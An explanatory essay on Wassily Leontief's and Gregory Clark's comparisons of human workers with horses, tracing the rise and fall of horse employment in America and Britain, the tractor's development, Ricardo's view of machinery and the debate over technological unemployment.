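# Wassily Leontief's and Gregory Clark's comparisons of human workers with horses

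## Horses as workers, and the economics needed to follow the comparison

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief argued that computers would reduce the role of human labor in production as tractors had reduced that of horses. In 2007, the economic historian Gregory Clark used the example of England's working horses to ask why machines had not already done the same to unskilled workers.

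Leontief founded input-output analysis, which traces how much each industry buys from the others. An economist can use an input-output table to estimate how much more leather, labor and machinery a country needs to make 10 percent more shoes. According to Econlib, an online library of economics, Leontief calculated a table for the American economy in 1941, while a professor at Harvard, and won the Nobel Prize in 1973 for this work and its later refinements. Clark compares workers with horses in *A Farewell to Alms*, a brief economic history of the world that he wrote at the University of California, Davis.

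### The terms, with a farm horse as the example

A factor of production is an input that producers use to make goods and services, such as labor, land, machines or draft animals. On an American farm in 1910, the horse, the field, the plow and the man who worked it were all factors of production.

The marginal product of a factor is the extra output gained by adding one more unit of it. Suppose a farmer harvests 90 tons of grain with three horses and 100 tons with four. The fourth horse has a marginal product of ten tons, although the average per horse is 25. Whether it is worth keeping depends on the value of those ten tons, not on the average. If the farmer buys a tractor and sells two of his horses, the harvest per remaining horse goes up, yet a third horse might now add almost nothing. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) argue in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that hiring and pay likewise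 depend on workers' marginal product, which can fall when a machine takes over their tasks, even as output per worker rises.

A real wage is what a worker's pay can buy. If a farmhand's pay doubles and so does the price of everything he buys, his real wage has not changed. A horse earns no wage, but it has an upkeep cost, which is the cost of keeping a worker or animal alive and working. For a horse, this covers feed, stabling and care, and feed was the largest item. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, a study of the tractor in American agriculture, estimate that a mature farm horse needed the crop from about three acres each year, and that between 1880 and 1920 farm draft animals ate the output of roughly 22 percent of harvested American cropland. Care also took human time, which the Department of Agriculture estimated at 792 million hours in 1944.

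If the value of a horse's marginal product falls below the cost of its upkeep, the owner loses money by keeping it. A pay cut cannot fix this, because the horse already receives only its upkeep. The horse may still have a comparative advantage in some task, meaning that it gives up less of other output to do the task than any other worker would, but the work will not necessarily cover the cost of its upkeep.

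Whether a machine pushes a horse below that floor depends on how many of the horse's tasks the machine can do. A farm horse plowed, harrowed, weeded between crop rows, pulled harvesting equipment and hauled loads. A general substitute is a machine that can replace a worker or animal in nearly all its tasks, and for most of the nineteenth century no such machine existed for the horse.

### Why the railway raised the demand for horses

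Steam engines took over driving stationary machinery, and locomotives took over long-distance haulage. Horses lost coaching work abruptly. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, twenty-nine daily coaches ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one did by 1833.

But passengers and freight rarely began or ended their journeys at a railway station. The historian F.M.L. Thompson wrote that without carriages and carts the railways would have been "like stranded whales". *horse drawn society* (2008) quotes this remark and reports that in 1872 the London and South Western railway company paid £54 17s for a type of horse that had cost it £44 10s five years before. Henry (2025), in *Horsepower in the Railway Age*, likewise traces the growth in horse numbers to the need to reach stations and to bring freight to the trains.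 In economists' language, the railway was a substitute for the coach horse and a complement to the cart horse, meaning that it made the cart horse's work worth more. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, horse employment in transport in England quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The country's working horses reached their greatest number, 3.25 million, only in 1901, according to the passage from Clark that *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* reproduces.

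Demand for horses also grew in American cities. Morris (2007), in *From Horse Power to Horsepower*, reports that the number of teamsters (drivers of horse teams) in ten large cities rose 328 percent between 1870 and 1900, while population rose 105 percent, and that railroads tended to own the largest urban fleets of horses. Rails laid in the street added to the demand, even though they let each horse pull twice the load. The omnibus, a large coach on a fixed route, ran 50 percent faster on tracks. Fares dropped, and by 1890 New Yorkers were taking 297 horsecar rides per person each year.

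Trains were not the only cause of this. Incomes and city populations were also growing fast, and richer people bought carriages and ordered more goods. Still, a railway company had to pay nearly a quarter more for the same kind of horse within five years, so there was plainly no shortage of work for horses. They stayed employed because many short trips remained that no engine of the time could handle.

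That remainder shrank as machines replaced horses "function by function," as Morris describes it. The electric streetcar took over urban passenger transport, cars first outnumbered horses in New York traffic counts in 1912, and the motor truck displaced the horse cart from freight in the 1920s.

### The American decline

The peak number of horses in the United States depends on which animals are counted. Olmstead and Rhode give 26.7 million horses and mules on farms in 1918, including foals and other young stock. The number of work stock, defined as animals aged three and over, peaked at 20.7 million in 1923. Neither figure includes horses off farms, which numbered about 3.45 million in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925. Adding them would bring the national total to about 29 million at the end of the 1910s.

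By 1960 fewer than 3 million horses and mules remained on farms, about 89 percent below the 1918 count and at least 85 percent below the 1923 peak in work stock. Manuelli and Seshadri (2013) report a similar decline in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, from more than 26 million animals in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960.

The decline took a long time to reach the typical farm. Census figures that Olmstead and Rhode compile show the source of power on American farms, as a percentage of all farms:

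| | 1940 | 1945 | 1950 | 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses or mules, no tractor | 53.0 | 38.8 | 30.5 | 17.4 |
| Horses or mules and a tractor | 18.6 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 20.4 |
| Tractor, no horses or mules | 4.5 | 9.5 | 23.2 | 37.6 |
| Neither | 23.9 | 26.8 | 22.6 | 24.7 |

In 1940, two decades after the peak, more than half of all farms had draft animals and no tractor, and fewer than one in twenty had a tractor and no draft animals. But the farms without tractors were mostly the smaller ones, and tractors already supplied about 65 percent of the draft horsepower on American farms, up from 11 percent in 1920.

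### How the tractor became a general substitute

Farmers kept using horses long after tractors appeared because early tractors could not do every job. The gasoline tractors of the 1900s were huge machines patterned on steam plows. They could plow, harrow and drive equipment by a belt, but they could not cultivate a field with a crop standing in it or power an implement they were towing. Olmstead and Rhode call animals and tractors "imperfect substitutes" in these decades. A farmer who bought a tractor for plowing still needed horses for other jobs, and because horses eat whether or not they work, he still paid much of their upkeep.

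Three improvements did the most to change this. The McCormick-Deering Farmall of 1924 was the first general-purpose tractor able to cultivate among growing row crops such as corn and cotton. It was also among the first with a power take-off, which transfers the engine's power directly to a towed implement and made the tractor better suited to harvesting equipment. In 1932 the manufacturer Allis-Chalmers put air-filled rubber tires on its new models. Rubber tires made the tractor fit for hauling, until then a job for horses, and let a farmer use one machine on widely separated fields.

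Farmers adopted the new designs quickly. General-purpose models made up 38 percent of tractor sales in 1935 and 85 percent in 1940. Within six years of the first rubber-tired models, 95 percent of new American tractors had rubber tires. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed any horses.

Their statistical evidence fits this account without quite proving it. Using state data for 1920 to 1959, they estimate that the growth of farms explains about 8 percent of the spread of tractors, and the falling cost of tractors and fuel relative to farm wages another 22 percent. They attribute most of the rest to the passage of time, which includes improvements in the machines but also the spread of information about them.

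Falling horse and feed prices slowed the adoption of tractors for a while. As tractors replaced horses on some farms, horses became cheaper everywhere. Farmers also put land that had grown horse feed to other uses, which lowered crop prices and, with them, the price of feed. In real terms, a mature horse in 1925 was worth less than half of what it had been worth in 1915. Tractor adoption slowed especially in the South, where farmers could buy the animals that northern farms and cities no longer needed.

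It also raises a puzzle, which a reader posed in the discussion of *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. A horse could pull as much as ever and its feed was getting cheaper, so why did its work stop paying for its upkeep? One reason is that tractors lowered the price of the work horses did. Another is that horses needed people to drive and look after them, and Manuelli and Seshadri find that horses became relatively unprofitable only when farm wages rose. Real farm wages halved between 1930 and 1934, then doubled between 1940 and 1950, when tractors spread faster. They give wages more weight than improvements in the machines, though by their index the quality of the average tractor more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. The two explanations are compatible, since higher wages gave farmers a reason to replace their horses and the row-crop tractor made it possible.

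Breeders had seen the end coming well before then. Olmstead and Rhode compare the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising one from birth. They are tempted to call this ratio "Dobbin's q", after Tobin's q, a standard measure of whether investment pays. When the ratio fell by 10 percent and stayed down, breeders cut the number of colts relative to the herd by roughly 7 to 9 percent. By the mid-1920s, the main breeding states they examine typically had less than a third as many licensed stallions as ten years earlier. An owner would keep a horse as long as its work covered its upkeep, but raising a new one made sense only if its price would also repay three years of rearing costs. Horse numbers therefore fell chiefly because few colts replaced the animals that died. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, only about 6 percent went to federally inspected slaughterhouses.

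Tractors displaced people as well as horses. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 the tractor had cut the need for farm labor by the equivalent of 1.7 million workers, about a quarter of farm employment that year. Those people could look for work in town. In the railway age, coach horses could also be put to work there, but by 1925 trucks, cars and streetcars had replaced horses in nearly all of that work.

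### Ricardo's version of the worry, 1821

The fear that machines might leave workers with nothing to sell predates the tractor. The English economist David Ricardo told his fellow members of Parliament in 1819 that machines did not reduce the demand for labour, but he retracted the claim two years later. Acemoglu and Johnson think the misery of the hand-loom weavers, whose real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, probably contributed to his change of mind.

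Ricardo set out the new view in "On Machinery", a chapter he wrote for the 1821 edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, the book's third. He imagines a capitalist who spends £13,000 a year on wages and makes a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist has half his men build a machine. The next year his profit is still £2,000, so he is no worse off, but he has only £5,500 left for wages, less than half of what he had before.

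Ricardo's chapter also has an example with farm horses, but in it they are the labor-saving device rather than the workers being replaced. If a farmer with a hundred men could raise a larger crop by using the food of fifty of them to feed horses, he would make the exchange. The fifty men would be surplus unless his income rose enough to employ them as well. Ricardo still did not want to discourage machinery, because he expected the savings from higher profits to create new employment in time. He also assumed that machines needed people to build and work them.

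In a letter of 30 June 1821, Ricardo dropped that last assumption to see what would follow. He was writing to the Scottish economist J.R. McCulloch, who had just argued in print, persuaded by Ricardo's own earlier reasoning, that no improvement in machinery could reduce the demand for labor. If machinery could do all the work that labor did, Ricardo wrote, "there would be no demand for labour", and only a capitalist, able to buy or hire a machine, would be entitled to consume anything. The remark appears in this letter, which *The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo, Vol. 8* prints in full, and not in the chapter.

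## What Leontief wrote about horses and workers, 1979 to 1983

In his letter to McCulloch, Ricardo imagined, as a thought experiment, a machine that could do all the work of labor. Leontief thought computers were taking the economy in that direction, and between 1979 and 1983 he several times compared workers with horses to explain why displaced workers might not find new jobs as they had before.

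### Output per horse and the length of the working week

Leontief's article *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) appeared in the magazine Challenge and drew on his testimony to Congress that year. In it, he criticized the usual measure of labor productivity, total output divided by the number of workers or hours. Thirty years earlier, several thousand switchboard operators had handled a million long-distance calls, and by 1979 a few dozen could handle as many. Calls per operator had risen sharply and would become infinite when the last operator lost her job.

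He then did the same division for farms. If the harvest stays constant while tractors replace horses, the harvest per tractor falls and the harvest per horse rises, so horses appear more productive even as farmers get rid of them. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell so far between 1918 and 1960 that output per animal would have risen about ninefold even if harvests had not grown. Leontief wrote that the cost-effectiveness of horses compared with tractors had in fact fallen.

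Output per worker rises when machines replace workers, but it also rises when machines make workers more valuable, as Leontief said they had since the steam engine. The paradox therefore does not show that workers are being replaced as horses were, and rising output per worker is not evidence that they are safe.

Leontief cited the length of the working week as evidence that something had changed. In manufacturing, it had shortened from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s because families took part of their rising income as leisure. He called this voluntary technological unemployment. The normal week then stopped shortening and was still 41.8 hours in 1977, adjusted for longer vacations and more holidays, although real wages had kept rising and new machines had kept arriving. He expected the next round of technological unemployment to be involuntary, with some people losing their jobs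 while others worked full weeks.

That does not follow from the hours alone. The blog Conversable Economist suggests that technology also creates new goods and services, and that people may prefer to work to buy these instead of working less. Leontief thought Americans would probably have kept shortening their hours if real wages had risen even faster after the war.

He also did not expect investment to solve the problem. By his rough figures, creating one job had taken $10,000 of investment twenty years earlier, took $20,000 in 1979 and would easily take $50,000 twenty years later. A member of his research team had visited a new copper smelter that cost $450 million and needed fewer than fifty men per shift. Even with three full shifts, that is about $3 million per job. More investment would also bring in labor-saving machines sooner.

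Leontief concluded that market forces alone would no longer shorten the working week. Even when he first compared workers with horses, he noted that "human beings are not horses," because they can reason and, in a democracy, vote.

In the article, Leontief also names John Stuart Mill, probably by mistake, as the economist who at first argued that displaced workers would find equally good jobs and later changed his mind. Ricardo did this between 1819 and 1821, and Leontief may have confused the two.

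### Adam and Eve, and a farm in Iowa

In September 1982 Leontief published *The Distribution of Work and Income* in Scientific American. He wrote that earlier machines had replaced human muscle, and that new ones were taking over the functions of the nervous system, in services as well as in factories. If that continued, an economy could produce plenty while many people had no way to earn a share of it.

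Leontief illustrated this with Adam and Eve, who lived well in Paradise without working. Technological progress, he wrote, was slowly returning humanity there. But if people suddenly arrived, nobody would have a job, so nobody would receive wages, and without new rules for distributing income "everyone would starve in Paradise."

His other example was a prosperous farm in Iowa. Fifty years earlier the family had worked 75 or 80 hours a week with a team of horses and possibly a tractor, and its income was mostly payment for that labor. By 1982 machines did most of the work and the family worked far fewer hours. Its labor might have earned less than before at the going hourly rate, but the family lived much better because it also received the income from its machinery. For this reason, Leontief called the change "smooth and practically painless".

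The farmer and his horses both lost hours of work to machines, but the farmer prospered because he owned the machines. Ricardo had made the same point in his letter of 1821, and it explains why Leontief wanted to supplement workers' pay with other kinds of income.

The example leaves out the families who did not keep their farms. According to Conversable Economist, agriculture employed 25 to 30 percent of American workers in the early 1930s and 2 to 3 percent in 1982. About 90 percent of this family's neighbors would have left farming, so the transition was painless for those who ended up owning the machines and very disruptive for most of the rest.

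Leontief put the political side more bluntly in a short piece for the newsletter Bottom Line Personal on April 30, 1983. He wrote that tractors, cars and trucks had made horses unnecessary, and that farmers got rid of them without causing a political problem, "since horses don't vote." He also wrote that a farmer could not postpone the change to tractors by feeding his horses less oats. This was a stronger claim than he had made in 1979, when he accepted that a general wage cut would delay the adoption of machines for a time. Within two months he had returned to the weaker claim.

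### The argument of the symposium essay

Leontief gave the keynote speech at a National Academy of Engineering symposium in June 1983, according to the Cato Institute's *Does more technology create unemployment*. His essay "National Perspective: The Definition of Problems and Opportunities" contains the most complete version of the horse comparison. It comes directly after the introduction in the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983). The blog Fabius Maximus reprints the essay with added headings and emphasis.

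Leontief first explained why earlier machines had been good for workers. Engines took over physical effort, but people still had to control them, and more complicated machinery required more mental skill. Demand for labor therefore rose, and competition between employers raised real wages.

Leontief also argued that computers and robots replace mental work. In principle, he wrote, a machine can replace any worker who does his job by following specific instructions. He concluded that the role of humans as the most important factor of production would shrink like that of farm horses, which was "first diminished and then eliminated by the introduction of tractors." But his premise covers only workers who follow instructions, so his conclusion about human labor as a whole requires that most jobs be of that kind.

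Leontief then addressed the standard reply that a worker who loses a job in one industry will necessarily find one in another, perhaps after retraining. He said this was as invalid as claiming that horses displaced from transport and agriculture could necessarily have been put to some other productive use. His logic was right, because one counterexample refutes a claim about what must happen. But the example of horses does not show that displaced workers will fail to find jobs. Horses found other work after the railways took over coaching, though not after tractors and trucks arrived.

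Leontief argued that workers could keep their jobs for a while by accepting less pay, just as smaller oats rations could have delayed the tractor. For example, if plowing an acre costs $10 with horses and $12 with a tractor, and the tractor's cost falls by 5 percent a year, the tractor becomes cheaper in the fourth year. Cutting rations until horse plowing costs $8 delays this by four years, to the eighth year. If the tractor's cost falls by 10 percent a year, the same cut delays it by only two years. The farmer cannot keep cutting rations, because a horse needs a minimum amount of feed to work. Leontief thought the limits for human wages were "narrow" and "very sensitive indeed."

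Leontief assumed that machines would improve without limit, but his argument holds as long as the machine's cost falls below the lowest cost at which the horse or the worker can do the same job. The slower spread of tractors in the 1920s supports his claim about delay, although the price of horses and feed fell then, rather than the size of the ration.

Leontief also had to explain why the economy was still adding jobs in services if computers were replacing mental work there even faster than in heavy industry. He thought the service sector was growing because people spend a larger share of their income on services as they grow richer, and because companies buy in services they used to provide for themselves. Employment figures show only the combined effect of this growth and the loss of jobs to computers. He argued that the shift toward services must slow once they make up 60, 70 or 90 percent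 of output, and that computers would then eliminate more jobs than the shift added.

This step is the weakest in Leontief's argument because services cannot exceed 100 percent of output, but their total size and variety can keep growing as the economy grows. Conversable Economist makes a related criticism, that Leontief wrote very little in his 1982 article about the new industries and jobs that technology creates. To show that computers must eventually reduce employment, he needed to show that they replace workers faster than the demand for services grows. He acknowledged that nobody could interpret the employment figures properly without a much more detailed study of how electronic devices were displacing labor.

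If Leontief was right, the competition that had raised wages for two centuries would start to lower them, along with labor's share of national income. Industries that had moved to countries such as Korea and Taiwan for cheap labor would tend to return, because wages would be a shrinking part of their costs. Leontief wrote that the market would rebalance the supply and demand for labor, but in the way it had "efficiently eliminated the use of horses in agriculture." He added that the outcome would have been very different if horses had been able to vote and join a political party. He joked that Congress could have put the "20 million unemployed horses" out to pasture and charged the cost to the military budget. His figure is close to the 1923 peak in the number of working horses and mules on American farms.

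### Wording and dates

In another version of the sentence about tractors, cited to page 3 of the symposium volume, Leontief (1983) writes that the role of horses decreased "to the point where they were all replaced by tractors." The meaning is the same, but only the reprinted essay has the phrase "first diminished and then eliminated".

The symposium essay is easy to confuse with one published that September in *Population and Development Review*. In that essay, *Technological Advance, Economic Growth, and the Distribution of Income*, Leontief (1983) argued that the price mechanism had distributed income well in the nineteenth century because technology then made labor more important, and that computers were now making it less important. Hagemann, in *Leontief and his German period*, quotes the essay's warning that the specter of technological unemployment had returned and that "this time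 it will not retreat". The essay's abstract does not mention horses, and the tractor sentence should be credited to the symposium essay.

Some accounts date the comparison much too early. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives the year as 1966 without a reference, and the only work by Leontief that it cites is his 1982 *Scientific American* article. The mistake may come from his book *Input-Output Economics*, which first appeared in 1966 and whose second edition, in 1986, reprinted the 1982 article.

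### Two projections

In the 1982 article, Leontief also cited an Austrian study from the year before, the first attempt to estimate the effects of microelectronics with an input-output model. It projected that Austrian unemployment would rise from 2 to 10 percent by 1990 if working hours did not fall. Cutting a 40-hour week by little more than three hours would have kept unemployment at 2 percent, provided that the cut did not change costs or output. The work that employs 90 percent of the labor force at 40 hours a week would employ 98 percent at about 36.7 hours.

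Leontief and Faye Duchin published their projections for the United States in 1986, in *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers*. Duchin was his colleague at the Institute for Economic Analysis, which he had founded at New York University. Their model covered 89 industries and 53 occupations. They adjusted the amounts of labor and equipment each industry needs per unit of output to reflect the spread of computers and robots, then added up the workers required. They also counted the extra jobs in making the new equipment, which Hagemann considers the study's main advance. He also points out that they treated the United States as a closed economy, an assumption that would not work for a country as dependent on trade as Germany.

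Leontief and Duchin estimated that automation would save about 10 percent of American labor over twenty years, or roughly half a percent a year, compared with producing the same goods using the older methods. Between 1870 and the mid-1940s the manufacturing week had shortened by about 0.6 percent a year, so a return to that pace would have absorbed the entire saving. They thought that automation need not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell much faster, by about 5 percent a year between 1918 and 1960. The detailed forecast was far milder than Leontief's comparison with horses suggests, though the two are compatible because he had set no date for the decline he described.

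### Shorter hours, public payments and creative imagination

As a remedy, Leontief proposed sharing the remaining work through shorter days, fewer workdays, longer vacations, earlier retirement and more years of schooling. He also proposed what he called income policy, meaning public payments that supplement earnings from work.

Leontief rejected raising hourly wages to make up for the lost hours, because higher wages would give employers a further reason to buy machines. In 1979 he had also argued that a raise large enough to make people choose shorter weeks would leave too little of the national income for investment. He wanted wages to keep reflecting competition from machines and the supplement to come from outside the labor market. Social Security, Medicare and unemployment insurance already worked this way, and some European countries paid supplements to people on short hours.

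In the September 1983 essay, Leontief adapted the advice to a country's wealth. Rich countries could choose anything from unemployment relief to full Swedish-style income policies. Poor countries could seldom manage direct payments efficiently, so for them he recommended public works and employing more people than the work required.

Leontief opposed slowing technology down. Some advocates of full employment wanted the government to favor production methods that used more labor. He called this "Luddite medicine", after the English textile workers who wrecked knitting machines, and thought it would do more harm than the unemployment it was meant to cure. He wanted the extra output from the machines and a fairer distribution of it.

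The Cato Institute accepted that Leontief was no Luddite but denied that the problem existed in the form he described. It argued that people would respond to any lasting fall in the need for labor by freely choosing shorter workdays and fewer earners per family, as they had in the past. Workers who stayed unemployed, in its view, were mostly holding out for jobs that paid more than a competitive market would. Leontief agreed about the past but expected the future to be different because the working week had hardly changed in more than thirty years.

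Much more leisure would also require the work ethic of industrial society to give way. Some feared that people would not know what to do with free time. Leontief replied that idleness had not demoralized the Victorian upper classes, some of whom went hunting while others produced great poetry and science. A year later the computer scientist Nilsson (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, likewise argued that most people would rather do something other than their present jobs, and so should welcome machines that did the work for them.

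Near the end of the symposium essay, Leontief wrote that creative imagination was "the only faculty that seems to be irreplaceable by machines", and that art, science and leadership all depended on it. But he did not expect it to provide jobs for everyone, since only a few outstanding people win wide recognition for theirs. He thought most people would use their imagination in private life, and he wanted schools to prepare them for this by developing their taste and their capacity for unpaid cultural pursuits.

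## Clark's passage on the working horses of England, 2007

Leontief used the horse to argue about the future of work, but Clark was asking about the past. Machines had been spreading through the English economy for two centuries, yet unskilled workers, who seemed the easiest people to replace, had become much richer. Clark wanted to know why horses had fared worse.

### The passage and its draft

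The passage is on page 286 of the published book, according to *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. Clark introduces the horse as "a type of employee" whose job largely vanished in the early twentieth century. The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution. By then railways had taken over long-distance haulage and steam engines drove machinery, but horses still plowed fields, pulled wagons, carriages and canal boats, worked in the mines and carried armies into battle. The internal combustion engine then displaced them rapidly, and by 1924 fewer than two million remained. Clark concludes that all of them could always have stayed in work at a low enough wage, but that this wage would not have covered their feed.

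A draft of the book dated 1 October 2006, on Clark's university's website, has nearly the same passage in chapter 12, where he adds that the wage "certainly did not pay to breed fresh generations of horses". Later British figures support this. Evans (1951), in *Horses on Farms Today*, reports that the number of working horses on farms in England and Wales fell by almost half between 1939 and 1950, while the number of heavy foals fell by 89 percent.

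In the draft's introduction, Clark gives a different history. He writes that about one million horses worked in Britain in the early nineteenth century and that most of these had disappeared a hundred years later, "swept aside by steam and internal combustion engines". He says that once their value in production had fallen below the cost of their feed, they went to the knacker's yard to be slaughtered. The National Army Museum's *Horse power in the First World War* supports his starting figure, giving just over a million horses in Britain in 1811. But it also gives more than three million in 1901, so steam had not swept horses aside.

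The chapter's version is therefore the one to rely on. It is less comforting, because demand for horses rose for a century before their numbers collapsed. If steam had quickly made horses redundant, a century of rising demand for human labor would suggest that people were safe from the same fate.

### Checking the horse figures

The draft cites page 80 of Thompson's 1976 article *Nineteenth-Century Horse Sense* for both totals. The totals almost certainly cover Great Britain, not just England, and probably include horses that weren't working.

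Clark's figure for 1924, "fewer than two million", is the easier one to trace. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, the Board of Trade's counts of all horses and ponies in Great Britain found 2,079,122 in 1917, 2,081,457 in 1920 and 1,892,205 in 1924. The last count fits Clark's figure.

Nobody made such a count in 1901, but there was a yearly census of farms. The website A Vision of Britain through Time gives about 1.51 million horses on farms in Great Britain that year (*Generalised Categories for Horses as reported by the Agricultural Census*) and 1.16 million in England alone. England could have had 3.25 million horses only if another 2.09 million were kept outside farms, which is about as many as all of Great Britain had in 1917. The animal charity SPANA also gives 3.25 million for 1901, but for all of Britain, and says half of them were on farms.

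The 1901 total must also be an estimate, because in 1912 the minister responsible for agriculture told Parliament that he had no statistics on horses outside the farm returns (Hansard, 1912). The year of the peak is therefore uncertain too. According to Hansard, the number of horses on British farms was still rising, from 1.50 million in 1900 to 1.55 million in 1910. The total can have peaked in 1901 only if the number of horses off farms was already falling faster than the number on farms was rising.

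If the estimate is roughly right, subtracting the farm horses shows where the decline took place:

| Horses in Great Britain, millions | 1901 | 1924 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All horses | 3.25 (estimate) | 1.89 | −42% |
| On farms | 1.51 | 1.19 | −21% |
| Elsewhere | 1.74 | 0.70 | −60% |

About three-quarters of the fall happened off the farm. Clark was right to blame the internal combustion engine, but at this stage it replaced horses mostly through trucks, buses and cars. Evans reports that 77 percent of the vehicles entering the City of London were horse-drawn in 1911, and fewer than 1 percent by about 1950. England and Wales had fewer than 20,000 tractors as late as 1930. The number of working farm horses there fell from nearly one million in 1910 to 549,000 in 1939, but Evans attributes most of that decline to a smaller plowed area and to motor transport on the roads. Tractors had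 a serious effect only from the late 1930s.

Engines may not explain the whole drop before 1924. Most of it had happened by 1917, when the army had been taking civilian horses for three years, and some of it may come from comparing an estimate with a count. Clark's word "rapidly" also describes the streets of London better than the rest of the country. Elsaesser (2022), in a doctoral thesis on the British working horse, argues that the economy remained horse-drawn until the 1950s and that energy use changes slowly.

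### A job that does not pay for its keep

In the draft, Clark discusses Ricardo's chapter on machinery before turning to the horse. Ricardo had shown that machines could put people out of work, but his example assumed a fixed subsistence wage. Economists later realized that if employers can vary the mix of machines and workers enough, every kind of labor has a positive marginal product, so everyone can find a job at some wage. Clark thought this reassurance had little practical value, because it doesn't show how low that wage might be.

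Suppose a cart horse earns its owner £40 a year and costs £30 to keep. If trucks bring down the price of haulage until the horse earns only £20, it is still useful, but the owner loses £10 a year by keeping it. A worker can likewise have a positive marginal product but earn too little to live on.

Clark's claim that some wage would always have kept the horses in work is slightly too strong, because a horse also needs a driver. Evans thought farmers switched to tractors mainly because one man could do much more work with a tractor in a day. If horses slow a plowman down enough, the farmer will leave them in the stable even if their feed is free.

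The same can be true of people. According to the blogger Greenspun, one of the book's central points is that modern industrial processes are less tolerant of careless workers than older processes were. He writes that a factory where one mistake can spoil $1 million of material would not want some workers even at a penny an hour.

### Why wages gained more than rents and profits

The fate of the horse made the history of unskilled pay look surprising. Clark writes that owners of land and capital typically received half or more of all income in farming societies before the Industrial Revolution, but normally receive less than a quarter in modern industrial societies. His own figures for England show a smaller change. Labor's share rose from about 63 percent in the early eighteenth century to about 75 percent, so the share of land and capital fell from about 37 to 25 percent.

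He sets out the possible outcomes in an equation:

g_A = a·g_r + b·g_w + c·g_s

Here g_A is the growth of the economy's efficiency. The terms g_r, g_w and g_s are the growth in real payments per unit of capital, labor and land, and a, b and c are the shares of income that go to each. Efficiency gains have to go to someone, but the equation does not determine who. Wages could even fall while rents or profits rose.

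In England the gains went to wages. Owners of farmland gained almost nothing in the long run, and around 2000 the rent of an acre bought only as many goods as it had in the 1760s. Clark gives three reasons. People did not need more food as they grew richer, partly because machines had taken over heavy work. Male farm workers in parts of Britain ate about 4,500 calories a day in the 1860s, against about 2,700 for the average American man today. Farmers learned to grow more on each acre. And coal and oil supplied energy that would otherwise have come from the land. By the 1860s, coal sold in England was worth £66 million a year, compared with £114 million for everything English farms produced.

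Total payments to capital grew enormously, but only because the amount of capital did, since the return on each pound invested did not rise. Because of competition, most of the benefit of new machines went to customers. Britain had about 2,000 cotton firms by 1900, and they copied each other's methods by hiring away skilled workers. Railway companies had local monopolies, but customers could often take a rival's less direct route. By the 1860s railways earned no higher return than very safe investments such as government bonds.

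The growth terms for land and capital are close to zero, so the equation reduces to g_A ≈ b·g_w, where g_A is efficiency growth, b is labor's share, and g_w is wage growth. Labor's share is about 0.75, so each 1 percent gain in efficiency raised wages by about 1.3 percent.

Unskilled workers gained the most. Skilled building workers earned about twice as much as unskilled ones in the thirteenth century, but only 25 percent more by the time Clark wrote. Women who worked as farm laborers between 1770 and 1860 earned 43 percent of what men did, while unskilled women in modern Britain earned 80 percent of the male hourly rate. Clark also links women's relative gain to machines, because engines reduced the premium on physical strength.

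In Clark's own account, real wages rose only modestly until after the 1860s. By his figures, an unskilled couple earned 47 percent of the average adult income per person in the 1770s and 46 percent in the 1850s, so their relative position did not improve during the classic Industrial Revolution. In 2004 the share was 57 percent. Clark acknowledges that the economic historian Robert Allen found that real wages stagnated between 1800 and 1840, while output per worker rose 37 percent and the rate of profit doubled. He rejects this result because he considers the wage series behind it too pessimistic.

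### What people could do that machines could not

Machines took over much of the work of unskilled people. Threshing grain had taken as much as a quarter of all farm labor, and farmers had mechanized it by the 1860s. Reaping and mowing followed later in the century. Clark argues that workers still found well-paid jobs because they had two abilities that horses lacked and that machines could not yet supply cheaply.

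One advantage people had over machines was dexterity. People are good at recognizing and handling objects, and in 2006 machines were still surprisingly poor at it. People cooked hamburgers, cleaned hotel rooms, weeded gardens, drove trucks and stocked supermarket shelves. Some online grocers had built automated warehouses to pack their orders, but these failed, and the surviving firms paid unskilled workers to pick goods off the shelves. Computers had more easily taken over calculations that people find difficult, such as working out the stresses in a structure.

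The other ability was dealing with people. Clark explained its value by the difference between a product's price and its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. A farmer in 1700 sold his wheat at the market price, which was about equal to its marginal cost, so he had little reason to court customers. A restaurant that charges $10 for a meal costing an extra $4 to serve gains $6 from each additional customer, so it is worth paying a friendly waiter to attract them. Clark thought selling had become a huge part of the economy for this reason. Even call-center agents who followed a computer's instructions and used little judgment of their own were useful as the human face of the company.

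Neither ability is a permanent advantage, because the value of each depends on what machines can do and at what price. A horse's ability to pull a cart through a crowded street was also hard to replace until the motor truck.

### Fewer children than expected

Clark's other explanation is that smaller families limited the supply of workers. Before the Industrial Revolution, richer people in England had more surviving children. If that had continued, the population would have grown enormously, and the fixed supply of land would have held incomes down, as Ricardo feared. Instead, the average number of children born to an Englishwoman who lived through her childbearing years fell from nearly five between the 1540s and the 1890s to below two by 2000.

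The economist Gary Becker argued that richer parents choose to have fewer children because children take up a lot of time, which becomes more expensive as wages rise. Clark replies that high income alone cannot explain the fall in birth rates, because the richest men who left wills in England around 1620 had about four surviving children each, twice as many as the poorest. Better contraception cannot be the main cause either, because by the 1920s married couples had cut their birth rate by more than half using methods that had existed since the seventeenth century.

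Clark finds it more plausible that parents had always wanted two or three surviving children but needed more births to be reasonably sure of them. Nearly 40 percent of the poorest married men who left wills around 1620 had no living son. As child mortality fell, parents could safely have fewer children. Women may also have wanted smaller families than men did, and they gained more say in the late nineteenth century.

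Greenspun, in *Will smarter computers replace humans?*, summarizes the published book's account and adds limited immigration to the reasons why unskilled labor stayed scarce.

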